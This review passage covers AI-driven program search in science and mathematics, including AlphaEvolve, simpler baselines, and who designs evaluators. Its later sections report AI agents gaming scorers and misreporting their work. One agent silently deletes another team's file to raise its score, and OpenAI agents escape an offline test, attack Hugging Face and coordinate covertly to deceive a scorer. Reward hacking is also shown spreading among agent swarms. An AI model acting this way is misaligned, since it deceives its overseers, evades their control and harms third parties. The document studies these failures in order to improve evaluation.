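Outside Google, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argued that this method suits research on computer systems unusually well, because a researcher can run a proposed algorithm on a fixed workload and measure its performance. They used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve. Their case studies included scheduling jobs across cloud regions, ordering database transactions, running database queries that call a language model, and spreading work among the specialized parts of a mixture-of-experts model. In the best cases, the evolved algorithms ran five times as fast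 as leading human designs or cut costs by half.

### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

The AlphaEvolve white paper includes ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does. Novikov and colleagues ran them on matrix multiplication and kissing numbers, with three runs per setting, and every removal made the results clearly worse. To remove evolution, they gave the language model the same starting program every time. In the other ablations, they left out the background information in the prompt, used only a small model, let the system change only one function, or turned off the evolution of prompts.

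Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) reached a less favorable conclusion about evolution in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They gave each method $20 of model use on each of nine AlphaEvolve problems. Because AlphaEvolve isn't public, they tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI, and compared it with two simpler methods. Repeated sampling asks the model for a program many times without showing it earlier attempts, then keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. All the methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same bare description of each problem.

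Repeated sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Five of the problems give an idea of the spread:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Repeated sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| 26 circles in a square (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
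| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Sums and differences (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve's results come from an unknown and probably much larger budget, with more expert guidance. It is far ahead on kissing numbers, one of the two problems in the white paper's ablations. Gideoni's team expected this problem to reward gradual improvement, because models tend to write out a set of spheres directly instead of extending known constructions. That could explain why removing evolution hurt AlphaEvolve on this problem. But ShinkaEvolve also evolves its programs and did worst on kissing numbers, so evolution alone can't explain AlphaEvolve's lead.

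How people set up a problem had a larger effect than which search method they used. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in three out of three runs with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one out of three with a bare prompt. For the uncertainty inequality, every method had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions and to be easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, every method then reached 0.3482, a further gain about 20 times as large as the first.

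The simple methods also did well on other kinds of task. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each system could generate 50 programs. Sequential sampling also beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions. The mathematical comparisons, however, include only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and $20 is a modest budget for a hard problem. Gideoni's team think the result would hold at larger budgets, citing later work on formal proofs in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

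In another of the team's experiments, the systems designed procedures for answering questions from the AIME, a school mathematics competition, by calling a small language model several times. The searches scored each procedure on only three passes through the questions, so they selected partly for luck. The winning procedures lost more than 10% in accuracy on a new year's questions, which were probably harder. The simplest procedure, asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, lost only about 5% and beat them all on the new questions.

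Repeated sampling still relies on the evaluator to pick out the best program. These results call into question the value of feeding good programs back into the prompt, at least at this scale.

The language model matters too, though the most expensive one isn't always the best choice. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compares two models on an autocorrelation inequality. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 to 30 times less per token, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheaper model could not produce the most elaborate constructions. Runs that mixed in a cheaper model sometimes beat runs that used only the expensive one, perhaps because weaker models add variety.

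### What the edits change

Final scores don't show how a search made its progress. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program from 121 runs of four open systems, including ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and together the runs covered 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A judge model sorted the edits into nine kinds, and it mostly agreed with a person who labelled 200 of them without seeing the model's labels.

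The most common edits adjusted the numbers in a program, such as step sizes and time limits, but other kinds were more likely to raise the score. Edits that changed a program's overall design had 1.55 times the odds of doing so, edits that made it more efficient had 1.61 times, and edits that brought in an outside library had 3.58 times. The library figure is the least reliable of the three because it rests on 104 edits and was the only label on which the judge model and the person did not agree well.

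Much of the search was unproductive. About 30% of the lines of code that a typical run added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same lineage. In mathematics, the best program usually descended from the starting program through about six edits, so most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the progress was only tuning. They took programs from partway through the runs and used a standard optimizer to adjust the numbers without changing the structure, with 24 evaluator calls per program. This improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 of them, the team also compared the tuned score with the best score of the whole run, and 13 matched or beat it. In one run on placing points to avoid small triangles, 100 rounds of evolution reached 0.521, while tuning an intermediate program reached 0.886. The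 language model seems to have found a useful structure early and then used many expensive calls on work that an ordinary optimizer does better. AlphaEvolve's runs involve thousands of calls, so they may have more room for late changes of structure.

The team also went back to 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score, and sent the original prompt to a model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. This suggests that a typical sample from the same prompt would have achieved much of the gain at each step, and that the rest depended on chance.

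Some gains did not carry over to new tests. The programming-contest tasks have public tests, which guide the search, and private tests, which decide the ranking. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's best program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had gone up.

### Do stricter verifiers lead to better discoveries?

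In *Verifier strength does not buy discovery quality*, Chen, Zhang and Zhang (2026) tested whether a stricter evaluator produces better discoveries, as one might expect if the evaluator contributes so much to the results. The study was preregistered, meaning that they fixed the hypothesis and the main analysis before collecting the main data. The two tasks were scheduling orders in a factory and deciding how much of a vehicle's computing to hand over to roadside units, with traffic taken from the routes of Beijing taxis.

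Each candidate was a short rule that combined seven or eight features of a job. For each task, there were 100 pairs of sessions. In one session of each pair, a small language model proposed 20 rules, and the other session drew 20 at random. Three verifiers then screened the same rules. The weakest made minimal checks, the middle one applied all the constraints, and the strictest added a stress test. Among the rules that passed, the one with the best score on training data was tested once on new data. Chen's team predicted that the language model's lead over random proposals would grow as the verifier became stricter.

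The lead did not reliably grow as the verifier became stricter. In factory scheduling it was 0.28 with the weak and middle verifiers and 0.38 with the strict one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In the vehicle task it was 0.10 with the weak and middle verifiers and 0.06 with the strict one. A follow-up test that was not preregistered found that this drop was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0013).

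The weak and middle verifiers chose the same rule in 199 of the 200 pairs, so they could hardly have given different results. The strict verifier changed the choice in 14 factory pairs, which helped in 10 of them, and in 23 vehicle pairs, which helped in only 1. In one vehicle session, the stress test rejected a rule that would have scored 0.524 on the new data, and the replacement scored 0. The effect of strictness seemed to depend on how busy the roadside units were. In a later analysis, strictness did harm when the units were using 4% of their capacity and helped most at 22–23%.

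In the factory task, a wider choice of candidates improved the result more than the language model did. The best of 20 random rules beat the best of the model's 20 about half the time, and pooling the two sets raised the result by 1.52, several times the model's lead over the random rules. Pooling did not help in the vehicle task. Chen and colleagues noticed the pooling effect only after the fact and have preregistered a follow-up to test it.

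The main result may not apply to systems like AlphaEvolve. The language model had only half a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the search was very short, at 20 proposals. The verifiers also barely differed in strictness on the vehicle task, where each rejected only two more of the 310 test rules than the next weaker one. While writing its rules, the model received feedback only from the middle verifier. The strict verifier could remove candidates at the end but could not steer the model towards better ones, as an evaluator does in a long evolutionary run.

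The study also provides little evidence about whether discovery needs an evaluator. The three verifiers only decided which rules were eligible. In every condition, a program then scored the eligible rules on training data and chose the winner. Testing the need for an evaluator would require a condition without that score, such as one that picks an eligible rule at random.

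## Who writes the evaluator, and what is left to them?

In AlphaEvolve, people define what counts as a better solution, and the system searches for one. Someone therefore has to turn the open question into a well-structured problem before the search can start. This suggests that an evaluator moves the ill-structured part of research to the person who formulates the problem, rather than removing it.

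### Mathematicians revising their goals

For *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, researchers at Google DeepMind followed 11 mathematicians from universities in the US and Europe as they used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems they chose in combinatorics, geometry and probability. Some rarely wrote code. Each had a 45-minute introduction and could then ask the system's developers for help in a shared channel. The researchers interviewed them after three or four weeks and analysed their messages and experiments.

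The mathematicians created more than 2,300 experiments, about 210 each, across many problems. They rarely ran only one experiment per problem. One typical participant, working on the connectivity of matrices, began with short runs, changed the set-up between them, and only later let runs continue for several days.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a few hours of set-up per problem. That may understate the work for newcomers, since one of the paper's four mathematicians had helped to build AlphaEvolve. Google's in-house experts, whom the DeepMind team observed before the main study, spent many months learning which constraints and scores led to valid solutions. Neither paper measured how the mathematicians divided their time.

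A goal that is clear to a mathematician, such as "find a new lower bound for kissing numbers in 24 dimensions", can still suit AlphaEvolve badly. The in-house experts found that it did better on such problems when it evolved search programs than when it produced the points directly.

Another participant wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few hyperplanes, or flat cuts, as possible. The search stalled because the score did not show whether an arrangement was close to saving a cut. The participant asked about partial credit, but warned that slicing 99% of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them. A developer suggested a high penalty for each missed edge. If this penalty is larger than the penalty for one extra hyperplane, five cuts that miss an edge always score worse than six that miss none, but the score still improves as fewer edges are missed. Choosing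 this score took knowledge of both the mathematics and the system, and the need for it became clear only after a run had failed.

While watching runs, the mathematicians also checked whether the score was rising by more than chance or rounding error could explain. One participant knew that the interesting region was near −0.5 and could see that a run would never get there. Others found loopholes in their scores when the search exploited them. The DeepMind team calls this gradual discovery of the goal "intentmaking" and compares it to laboratory work, where a scientist studies nature and calibrates the instrument at the same time.

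Most of the mathematicians did not write the evaluator's code. A language model drafted it from their description, along with the starting program, and another model checked the draft for known loopholes. The user then ran a short test of the whole setup. One participant kept the description brief, expecting it to be easier to correct the model's guess than to specify everything in advance. In Google's internal tests, the first drafts were not always fully correct. The mathematicians still had to recognize when a draft evaluator measured the wrong thing.

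The study is small, and Google DeepMind was evaluating its own product. The participants also faced no strict limits on computing, so they lost little when a formulation was bad. People with tighter limits might plan more and experiment less.

### Faster encryption on Google's chips

Some goals need much less discovery. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) wanted to make existing encryption routines run faster. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A cloud company could use it to analyse a hospital's medical records without being able to read them. But such calculations need roughly a hundred to a hundred thousand times as much computing and memory as ordinary ones.

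The score was the running time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A candidate could also become faster by giving wrong answers or weakening the encryption, so the evaluator had to rule out both. For one encryption scheme, it encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate, decrypted the output and compared it with the right answer. For the other, it tested the candidate on a hidden set of inputs with known outputs. The encryption settings had to provide at least 128-bit security, meaning the best known attacks would take about 2¹²⁸ steps.

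AlphaEvolve, using 100 chips, cut the time for the first scheme's key operation from 10 milliseconds to 4 within 24 hours. It made two operations in the second scheme 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. The largest single gain came from deleting a conversion to 8-bit integers. The deletion was safe because the numbers always lie between 0 and 255, and their existing format can represent all of these exactly.

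Experts supplied much more than the score. The starting programs came from two libraries that specialists had already tuned for these chips. The prompts described the algorithms and the hardware, suggested strategies, and steered the search towards scheduling and data layout instead of new algorithms. The team also chose which functions AlphaEvolve could change.

At the end, a programmer reviews the best program before adding it to the library, because the tests cover only some of the possible inputs. Gorantala and colleagues would like to check automatically that the new code is equivalent to the old, but they describe this as an unsolved research problem. Even a large set of tests doesn't remove the need for review. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an agent's 11-hour run on a Google codebase with nearly 17,000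 unit tests. The engineers shipped two of the agent's optimizations and rejected four.

The encryption case gives less support to the idea that an evaluator only moves the difficulty to someone else. Cryptographers had defined "correct" and "secure" long before this project, so Gorantala's team could reuse their definitions. Much of the new evaluator can also be reused for the next routine, so structuring one problem reduces the work needed for others like it.

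### The dispute over BACON

Researchers had a similar argument in the 1980s about BACON, a series of programs by Simon, Pat Langley and others that found laws in tables of measurements. To rediscover Kepler's third law, the program started with each planet's distance from the Sun and the time it takes to orbit. If two quantities rose together, BACON tried their ratio, and if one rose as the other fell, it tried their product. It stopped when it found a quantity that stayed constant.

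| | Mercury | Earth | Jupiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (Earth = 1) | 0.387 | 1 | 5.203 |
| P (years) | 0.241 | 1 | 11.862 |
| D/P | 1.61 | 1 | 0.44 |
| D²/P | 0.62 | 1 | 2.28 |
| D³/P² | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program tries the ratio D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. Since D²/P rises as D/P falls, the program multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. This is Kepler's third law.

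Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, argued that such programs had made historical discoveries from essentially the same starting conditions as the scientists. The programs used heuristic search, which is guided by rules of thumb and which people also use to choose chess moves or diagnose patients. He concluded that scientific discovery needs no theory of its own.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi disagreed, drawing on a study of art students in the 1960s. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, some students treated the task as a problem to solve, while others spent much of their time finding a visual problem to work on. In Liu's (1996) summary of his case against Simon, Csikszentmihalyi argues that finding the problem is the critical part of creativity, and that BACON's problem, the right heuristics and the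 solution were all known in advance. In the Kepler example, someone had already chosen distance and period as the two columns to compare.

The objection applies only partly to AlphaEvolve. Nobody gave it the solution, since its best constructions were new, but people still chose the problems and the tests.

As Liu recounts, Newell, Shaw and Simon admitted in 1962 that their programs depended on programmers to supply significant problems. But they pointed out that one program, Logic Theorist, could choose new theorems to prove on the way to its goal. Liu replies that these were only subproblems of a problem that someone had already set.

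By 1987 Simon had a fuller answer, which was that scientists also find problems by heuristic search, often after a surprise. His example was his own first research project, a 1935 study of public recreation in Milwaukee. Two city departments were arguing over how to divide money between maintaining playgrounds and paying activity leaders. Economics had taught Simon that they should balance the return on the last dollar spent on each, but he saw nobody doing this, and he realized he couldn't see how anyone could, since there was no way to compare the two kinds of benefit. This gave him a new question, how people decide when they can't meet the conditions of economic theory, and he worked on it for the next 52 years.

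Simon thought a program could do everything in this story. He and Deepak Kulkarni had written KEKADA, which simulated the research strategy of the biochemist Hans Krebs. When a result differed from the program's expectations, it looked for an explanation. Simon admitted that he was "waving [his] hands", because he hadn't worked out which heuristics KEKADA would need to make his own discovery.

His account makes problem finding less mysterious and gives a plausible way to automate some of it. But his search began with a question from his professor, and the surprise depended on his training in economics. Surprise is also little help in deciding which of many odd observations deserves decades of work. Csikszentmihalyi thought recognizing a solution and proving it to others were the hardest parts of creativity, and BACON did not attempt the second.

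### Programs that choose questions and build tests

*AutoDiscovery*, a 2025 paper, describes a system that uses surprise as its score. Given a dataset, it proposes and tests hypotheses, favouring those whose results most change a language model's beliefs. Experts found two-thirds of its discoveries surprising too. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute that developed the system, reported that AutoDiscovery had found an unexpected signal in a large public cancer dataset and that researchers at Providence, a US health system, had confirmed it. People had chosen the dataset but not the hypothesis. Surprise is only a proxy for importance, since an error in the data can also be surprising.

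In other systems, people set the research goal and AI writes the evaluator. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026), for example, an "Objective Agent" writes proxy scores meant to estimate progress towards the goal. Another agent reviews the results and advises on what the next score should emphasize.

DuoDiscover, from October 2026, has agents develop both solutions and low-compute ways to test them. Kon, Jain and colleagues (2026) adapted it to processor design in *Discovering Bandwidth-Efficient Prefetchers to Shrink the Cache Hierarchy*. They used it to design a prefetcher, which guesses what data a processor will need and fetches it early into a cache, a small, fast memory. Fully testing one design requires simulating more than a thousand workloads, which takes over a day.

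The agents therefore build "yardsticks", short simulations that take from one second to 34 minutes. They submit promising designs to a middle test, which takes about two to four hours and determines which designs survive. Each new best design then gets the full test. In 13 days, the main run used yardsticks on about 19,800 designs, the middle test on 1,521 and the full test on 22. The final prefetcher made the simulated processor 9.2% faster than the baseline, compared with 3.5% for the human-designed winner of a 2026 championship.

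Kon and colleagues also checked how often the yardsticks ranked pairs of designs in the same order as the middle test:

| Workloads in the yardstick | Speed compared with the middle test | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 56 (the team's template) | 3 times as fast | 86% (19 of 22) |
| 16–20 | 26 times | 77% (55 of 71) |
| 7–15 | 65 times | 57% (142 of 250) |
| 6 or fewer | 59 times | 50% (67 of 135) |

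Agents could change the template freely, and they often made it use too little compute. About four-fifths of the comparisons fall in the last two rows, where the yardsticks were right only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. They were more useful for spotting progress. The middle test agreed with 60 of the 69 improvements that working yardsticks predicted. The errors did limited damage because a yardstick could affect only which designs an agent submitted.

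The agents also used simulations to decide what to work on. One modified its private copy of the simulator so that looking up memory addresses took no time, and some of Google's workloads ran up to 19% faster. Further tests showed that the processor was losing its address tables from one cache. The agent then designed a way to keep them there, which raised the search score by 1.24%. This resembles Simon's account of problem finding, because the agent discovered a specific new problem while working on a broader one.

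People had set the broader problem, and their choices affected the result. Kon's team evolved the best prefetcher on a simulated processor with two caches cut in half. It beat the designs from two runs with only one cache halved, even when all three designs ran with full-size caches. In that test, the other two gained 7.1% and 8.0%. The harder version of the problem may have produced a better general solution, but three runs are too few to rule out chance.

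Agents seem to find it harder to judge what a result means. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) gave four coding agents 40 open-ended tasks in ten scientific fields. The agents carried out analyses well but were weak at the scientific judgement needed to turn an analysis into a credible discovery. All four used the same language model, so other models might do better.

### What checks the evaluator?

Someone also has to check the test used to validate the yardsticks. Before the search, Kon and colleagues compared possible middle tests using eight published prefetchers. Shortening each simulation barely changed the prefetchers' ranking, but using fewer workloads changed which one came first, so they shortened the simulations and kept the workloads. The full test is still a simulation, so its results may differ from those of a real chip. For Google's job-scheduling rule, measurements in working data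 centres matched the simulator's results.

*Large Discovery Models* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of correction into the search. A statistical model predicts how well each candidate will do and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The system uses both to choose a few candidates for resource-intensive evaluation, and each result updates the model. But the paper's definition of discovery excludes problems for which nobody can yet specify the search space, the evaluation procedure or the objective.

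More demanding tests and real-world measurements can show that an easily computed score is a poor guide to a goal, but people have to choose the goal. In the encryption project, tests on the chips measured speed, but they couldn't show whether 128-bit security was enough or whether faster encryption was worth the effort. Sometimes a person also has to notice that a score doesn't measure what it should, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues did when they corrected evaluators from earlier work.

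A language model could also choose goals, but people would still have to decide whether to accept its choices. Human judgement doesn't guarantee a good answer either. In Milwaukee, no experiment could have shown how much playground maintenance was worth giving up for better activity leaders. Each department wanted more money for its own part of the work, and Simon acknowledged that his theory did not explain how their superiors chose between them.

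## What happens when the score and the goal come apart?

If one program in a thousand wrongly gets a high score, a researcher who scores ten programs has about a 1% chance of finding one. A search that scores ten thousand will almost certainly find one and keep it. So an evaluator can seem reliable when people test it by hand and still fail in a search.

A score can mislead in three ways, and each calls for a different check. If the score is noisy, evaluating the same candidate again gives a different score. If the evaluator has a loophole, it miscalculates what it is meant to compute, and an independent calculation gives a different answer. Third, a proxy can stop tracking the goal at high scores. Repeating or recalculating the score then gives the same result, and the error appears only when someone tests the candidate against the goal or a closer proxy.

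### Luck in the winning score

Among 1,000 equally good candidates, the top score's lead of about 3.2 standard deviations over the average is all luck. Usually the candidates differ in quality. Suppose quality and noise each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, and the top score of 1,000 is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 above the average. Because quality and noise vary equally, each contributes half of that lead on average, so the top scorer's quality is only about 2.3 above the average.

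| Candidates | Top score if all are equally good | Top score if quality varies as much as noise | Real part of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 5.45 | 2.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 6.88 | 3.44 |

A longer search still finds better candidates in this model, but their scores overstate their quality by more. Rerunning the winner shows its true quality, since its second score will average 2.3.

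If q is the spread of quality among candidates and s is the spread of noise in their scores, the share of the winner's lead that reflects quality is q² / (q² + s²). Late in a search, the leading candidates are often nearly equal in quality, so q is small. If q is a quarter of s, only about 6% of the lead reflects quality.

Repeated measurement helps, but it uses up evaluations. When the noise in the score has the same spread as the candidates' true quality, a researcher with a budget of 1,000 tests does better by testing 250 candidates four times each than by testing 1,000 candidates once. The winner's true quality is then about 2.5 standard deviations above average instead of 2.3, and the score overstates it by only 0.6. If the noise is just a quarter of the spread in quality, testing 1,000 candidates once does better, 3.1 against 2.8.

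These figures assume independent candidates. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, new programs are derived from earlier high-scoring programs, so a lucky score also affects what the system tries next. Agents that run their own experiments can make this problem worse by choosing when to stop. In the InnovationEval benchmark, some agents reran experiments to get lucky scores.

### Impossible scores in mathematics

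With noise, the winner is still likely to be a decent candidate. A loophole can produce a winner that is worthless.

The first problem tried in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* was to find how much a function must overlap with shifted copies of itself. Earlier work had proved that a certain ratio can't exceed 0.411, and the best known example reached 0.37. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and the evaluator estimated the areas involved numerically.

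Numerical integration estimates a function's area from its values at a limited number of points. A function with a thin spike at each of those points would appear to have a huge area when its true area is close to zero. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got impossibly high scores. The mathematicians' remedy would be to allow only bounded functions that stay constant on intervals of a fixed width, whose areas a program can add up directly. That restriction had worked well on several related problems.

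A second case involved no rounding or sampling error. In a network of points, the edge density is the share of pairs that are joined, and the triangle density is the share of triples in which all three pairs are joined. The problem is to find the curve that gives the lowest possible triangle density for each edge density. Alexander Razborov had already solved it, and the mathematicians wanted to see whether AlphaEvolve could recover his curve.

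AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve tried to minimise. The area was soon smaller than the area under Razborov's curve.

The mistake was connecting the points with straight lines. One network has an edge density of 1/2 and no triangles, and another has an edge density of 2/3 and a triangle density of 2/9. At an edge density of 0.6, the line between them gives a triangle density of 0.133. But Razborov's formula gives a minimum of 0.1415 there, so no network has those densities. AlphaEvolve had placed its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible.

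The mathematicians replaced the lines with bounds they could prove. Removing edges never creates triangles, so a network's triangle density is also an upper bound on the minimum at every lower edge density. Adding edges raises the triangle density by at most three times the increase in edge density. From each point, the new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left and a line of slope 3 to the right, then measured the area under all of them. That area can't be smaller than the area under the true curve, and the search converged on Razborov's curve.

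In both cases, the error was clear because a theorem showed that the score was impossible. On an open problem without a known limit, the straight-line evaluator would have reported a new record. A loophole that raises the score only a little is harder to spot, even when a limit is known.

The mathematicians call this a "cheating phenomenon". Their other examples involve evaluators that check whether a function is positive everywhere by testing it at a finite number of points, or that rely on unreliable answers from a cheap language model. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because if a program happens to exploit an error and scores well, the search will keep it and build on it.

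### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI publicly announced results that depended on a loophole. Its system, the AI CUDA Engineer, used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's chips. The company said that these kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software.

Outside programmers reran the published kernels and soon found problems. One, listed as about 150 times as fast as PyTorch's version, was in fact about three times slower. Sakana then acknowledged that its evaluation code had a memory loophole that let kernels avoid the correctness check in several cases.

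The likely mechanism was memory reuse. The evaluator ran PyTorch's version first, which could leave the correct answer in memory. A kernel that did little of the work could then return that answer as its own output in almost no time. Sakana apologized, strengthened its tests and said it would revise the paper.

The evaluator timed the kernels and checked their correctness, and without a working check the speed figures were meaningless. A 150-fold speed-up over heavily tuned software should also have prompted a closer look before publication. The error came to light quickly because Sakana had released the kernels and other people could run them.

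### A correct score that misleads

The sum-product problem in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* shows how a proxy can fail even when it is calculated correctly. The aim is to find a set of N numbers for which the collection of all sums of two members and the collection of all products of two members are both small. The mathematicians worked with remainders after division by a prime p, and with sets of about √p numbers. The best known construction gives collections of about N^1.5 members, and the open question is whether a smaller power is possible as N grows without limit.

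For primes near a billion, where N is about 32,000, AlphaEvolve found sets that came in slightly below N^1.5. The evaluator's count was correct. The mathematicians used Deep Think to analyse the program and then studied the construction themselves. They concluded that it resembled an older one for ordinary whole numbers, whose exponent is 2 minus a constant divided by log log N. This exponent is low only while log log N is small, and it rises towards 2 as N grows.

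The logarithm of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. At N = 32,000, log log N is about 2.3, and doubling it would take an N with 47 digits. The evaluator scored each program on several primes to encourage constructions that work in general, but the advantage disappears only at sizes far beyond any the search could test. Small programs and short simulations can mislead in the same way, though a larger test is usually possible.

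### How often do agents cheat?

A FunSearch program can exploit only the code that scores it. An agent with tools can also look for answers, edit files or break rules that the score doesn't check. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. An agent that passes a test by cheating may appear to have a skill it lacks.

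In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares 20 models on how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect.

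| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

In one run, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several software teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, which would have raised a score based on free space. The agent finished without reporting what it had done.

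The differences between the top and bottom of the table are large, but the test can't reliably rank models that are next to each other. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan paid for the tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Even the lowest rate matters in a long search. If 0.8% of attempts cheated, a hundred independent attempts would have a 55% chance of including at least one cheat, and a thousand would almost certainly include one. The cheating attempts would also be more likely than most to score well. Gray Swan's scenarios are not discovery problems, so the rates in a real search could be higher or lower.

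In the most serious case of 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their offline environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Faisal recounts that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later.

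Agents can also learn cheats from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, using six frontier models. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when there was no earlier work to see. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated.

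Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. In experiments that changed only the label, most agents copied a cheat marked as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

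Copied cheats are a particular concern for program search, which deliberately shows the model earlier candidates with high scores. Vaid studied agents that share a record of submissions, so the figures may not apply to FunSearch, where the model only writes a function. For searches run by agents, the results suggest deleting a cheat from the shared database and starting new sessions, since a cheat that is only marked as a failure can still be copied. Hiding agents' files from one another may also help, but it hides good ideas too.

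### Remedies and what they cost

Exact arithmetic removes one large class of loopholes. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and a search can find candidates that look valid only because of rounding. For the uncertainty inequality, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compared a fast evaluator that rounded with a slower but more reliable one that used exact fractions.

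Requiring exact calculations can also narrow the search. In a problem about how often points and lines can meet, a rounded calculation can't settle whether a point lies exactly on a line, so the team restricted the points to whole-number coordinates. Some arrangements don't fit on such a grid, so the search could never find them.

A common compromise is to search with rounded numbers and check the best result exactly. For kissing numbers, AlphaEvolve minimized the total overlap between spheres. Once this fell below about 10⁻²⁰, a mathematical argument could turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one. The team did not take this last step for its new spherical designs, which are sets of points whose averages match those of the whole sphere, so these designs remain high-precision candidates.

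Measuring a result a second way can catch errors in the first measurement. When AlphaEvolve searched for overlapping triangles with a small total area, the team computed the areas with a geometry library and then checked them by sampling points. For another problem, they tested polynomials at a limited number of points during the search and at more points afterwards. Checking only the winners takes little compute, but by then the search may have used all its compute exploiting a loophole.

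Held-out tests work on the same principle, and Pelleriti and colleagues used them to find overfitted programs in programming contests. These tests become less useful the more researchers use them to choose between candidates. If researchers publish whichever of 20 equally good finalists has the best held-out score, that score will be too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of the noise. An unbiased estimate then requires another set of tests that nobody has used for choosing.

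Closing a loophole before the run takes less work, but someone has to anticipate it. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner has four others equally far from it. Bunching the corners together makes the distances nearly equal without solving the problem, so the evaluator divided the error by the square of the shortest side. A shortest side of 0.01 therefore multiplied the error by 10,000. Another problem asked for infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another. Rounding errors could give nearly parallel cylinders a misleadingly good score, so the evaluator accepted only contacts inside a cube 100 units wide. This rule would also reject a genuine solution with a contact outside the cube.

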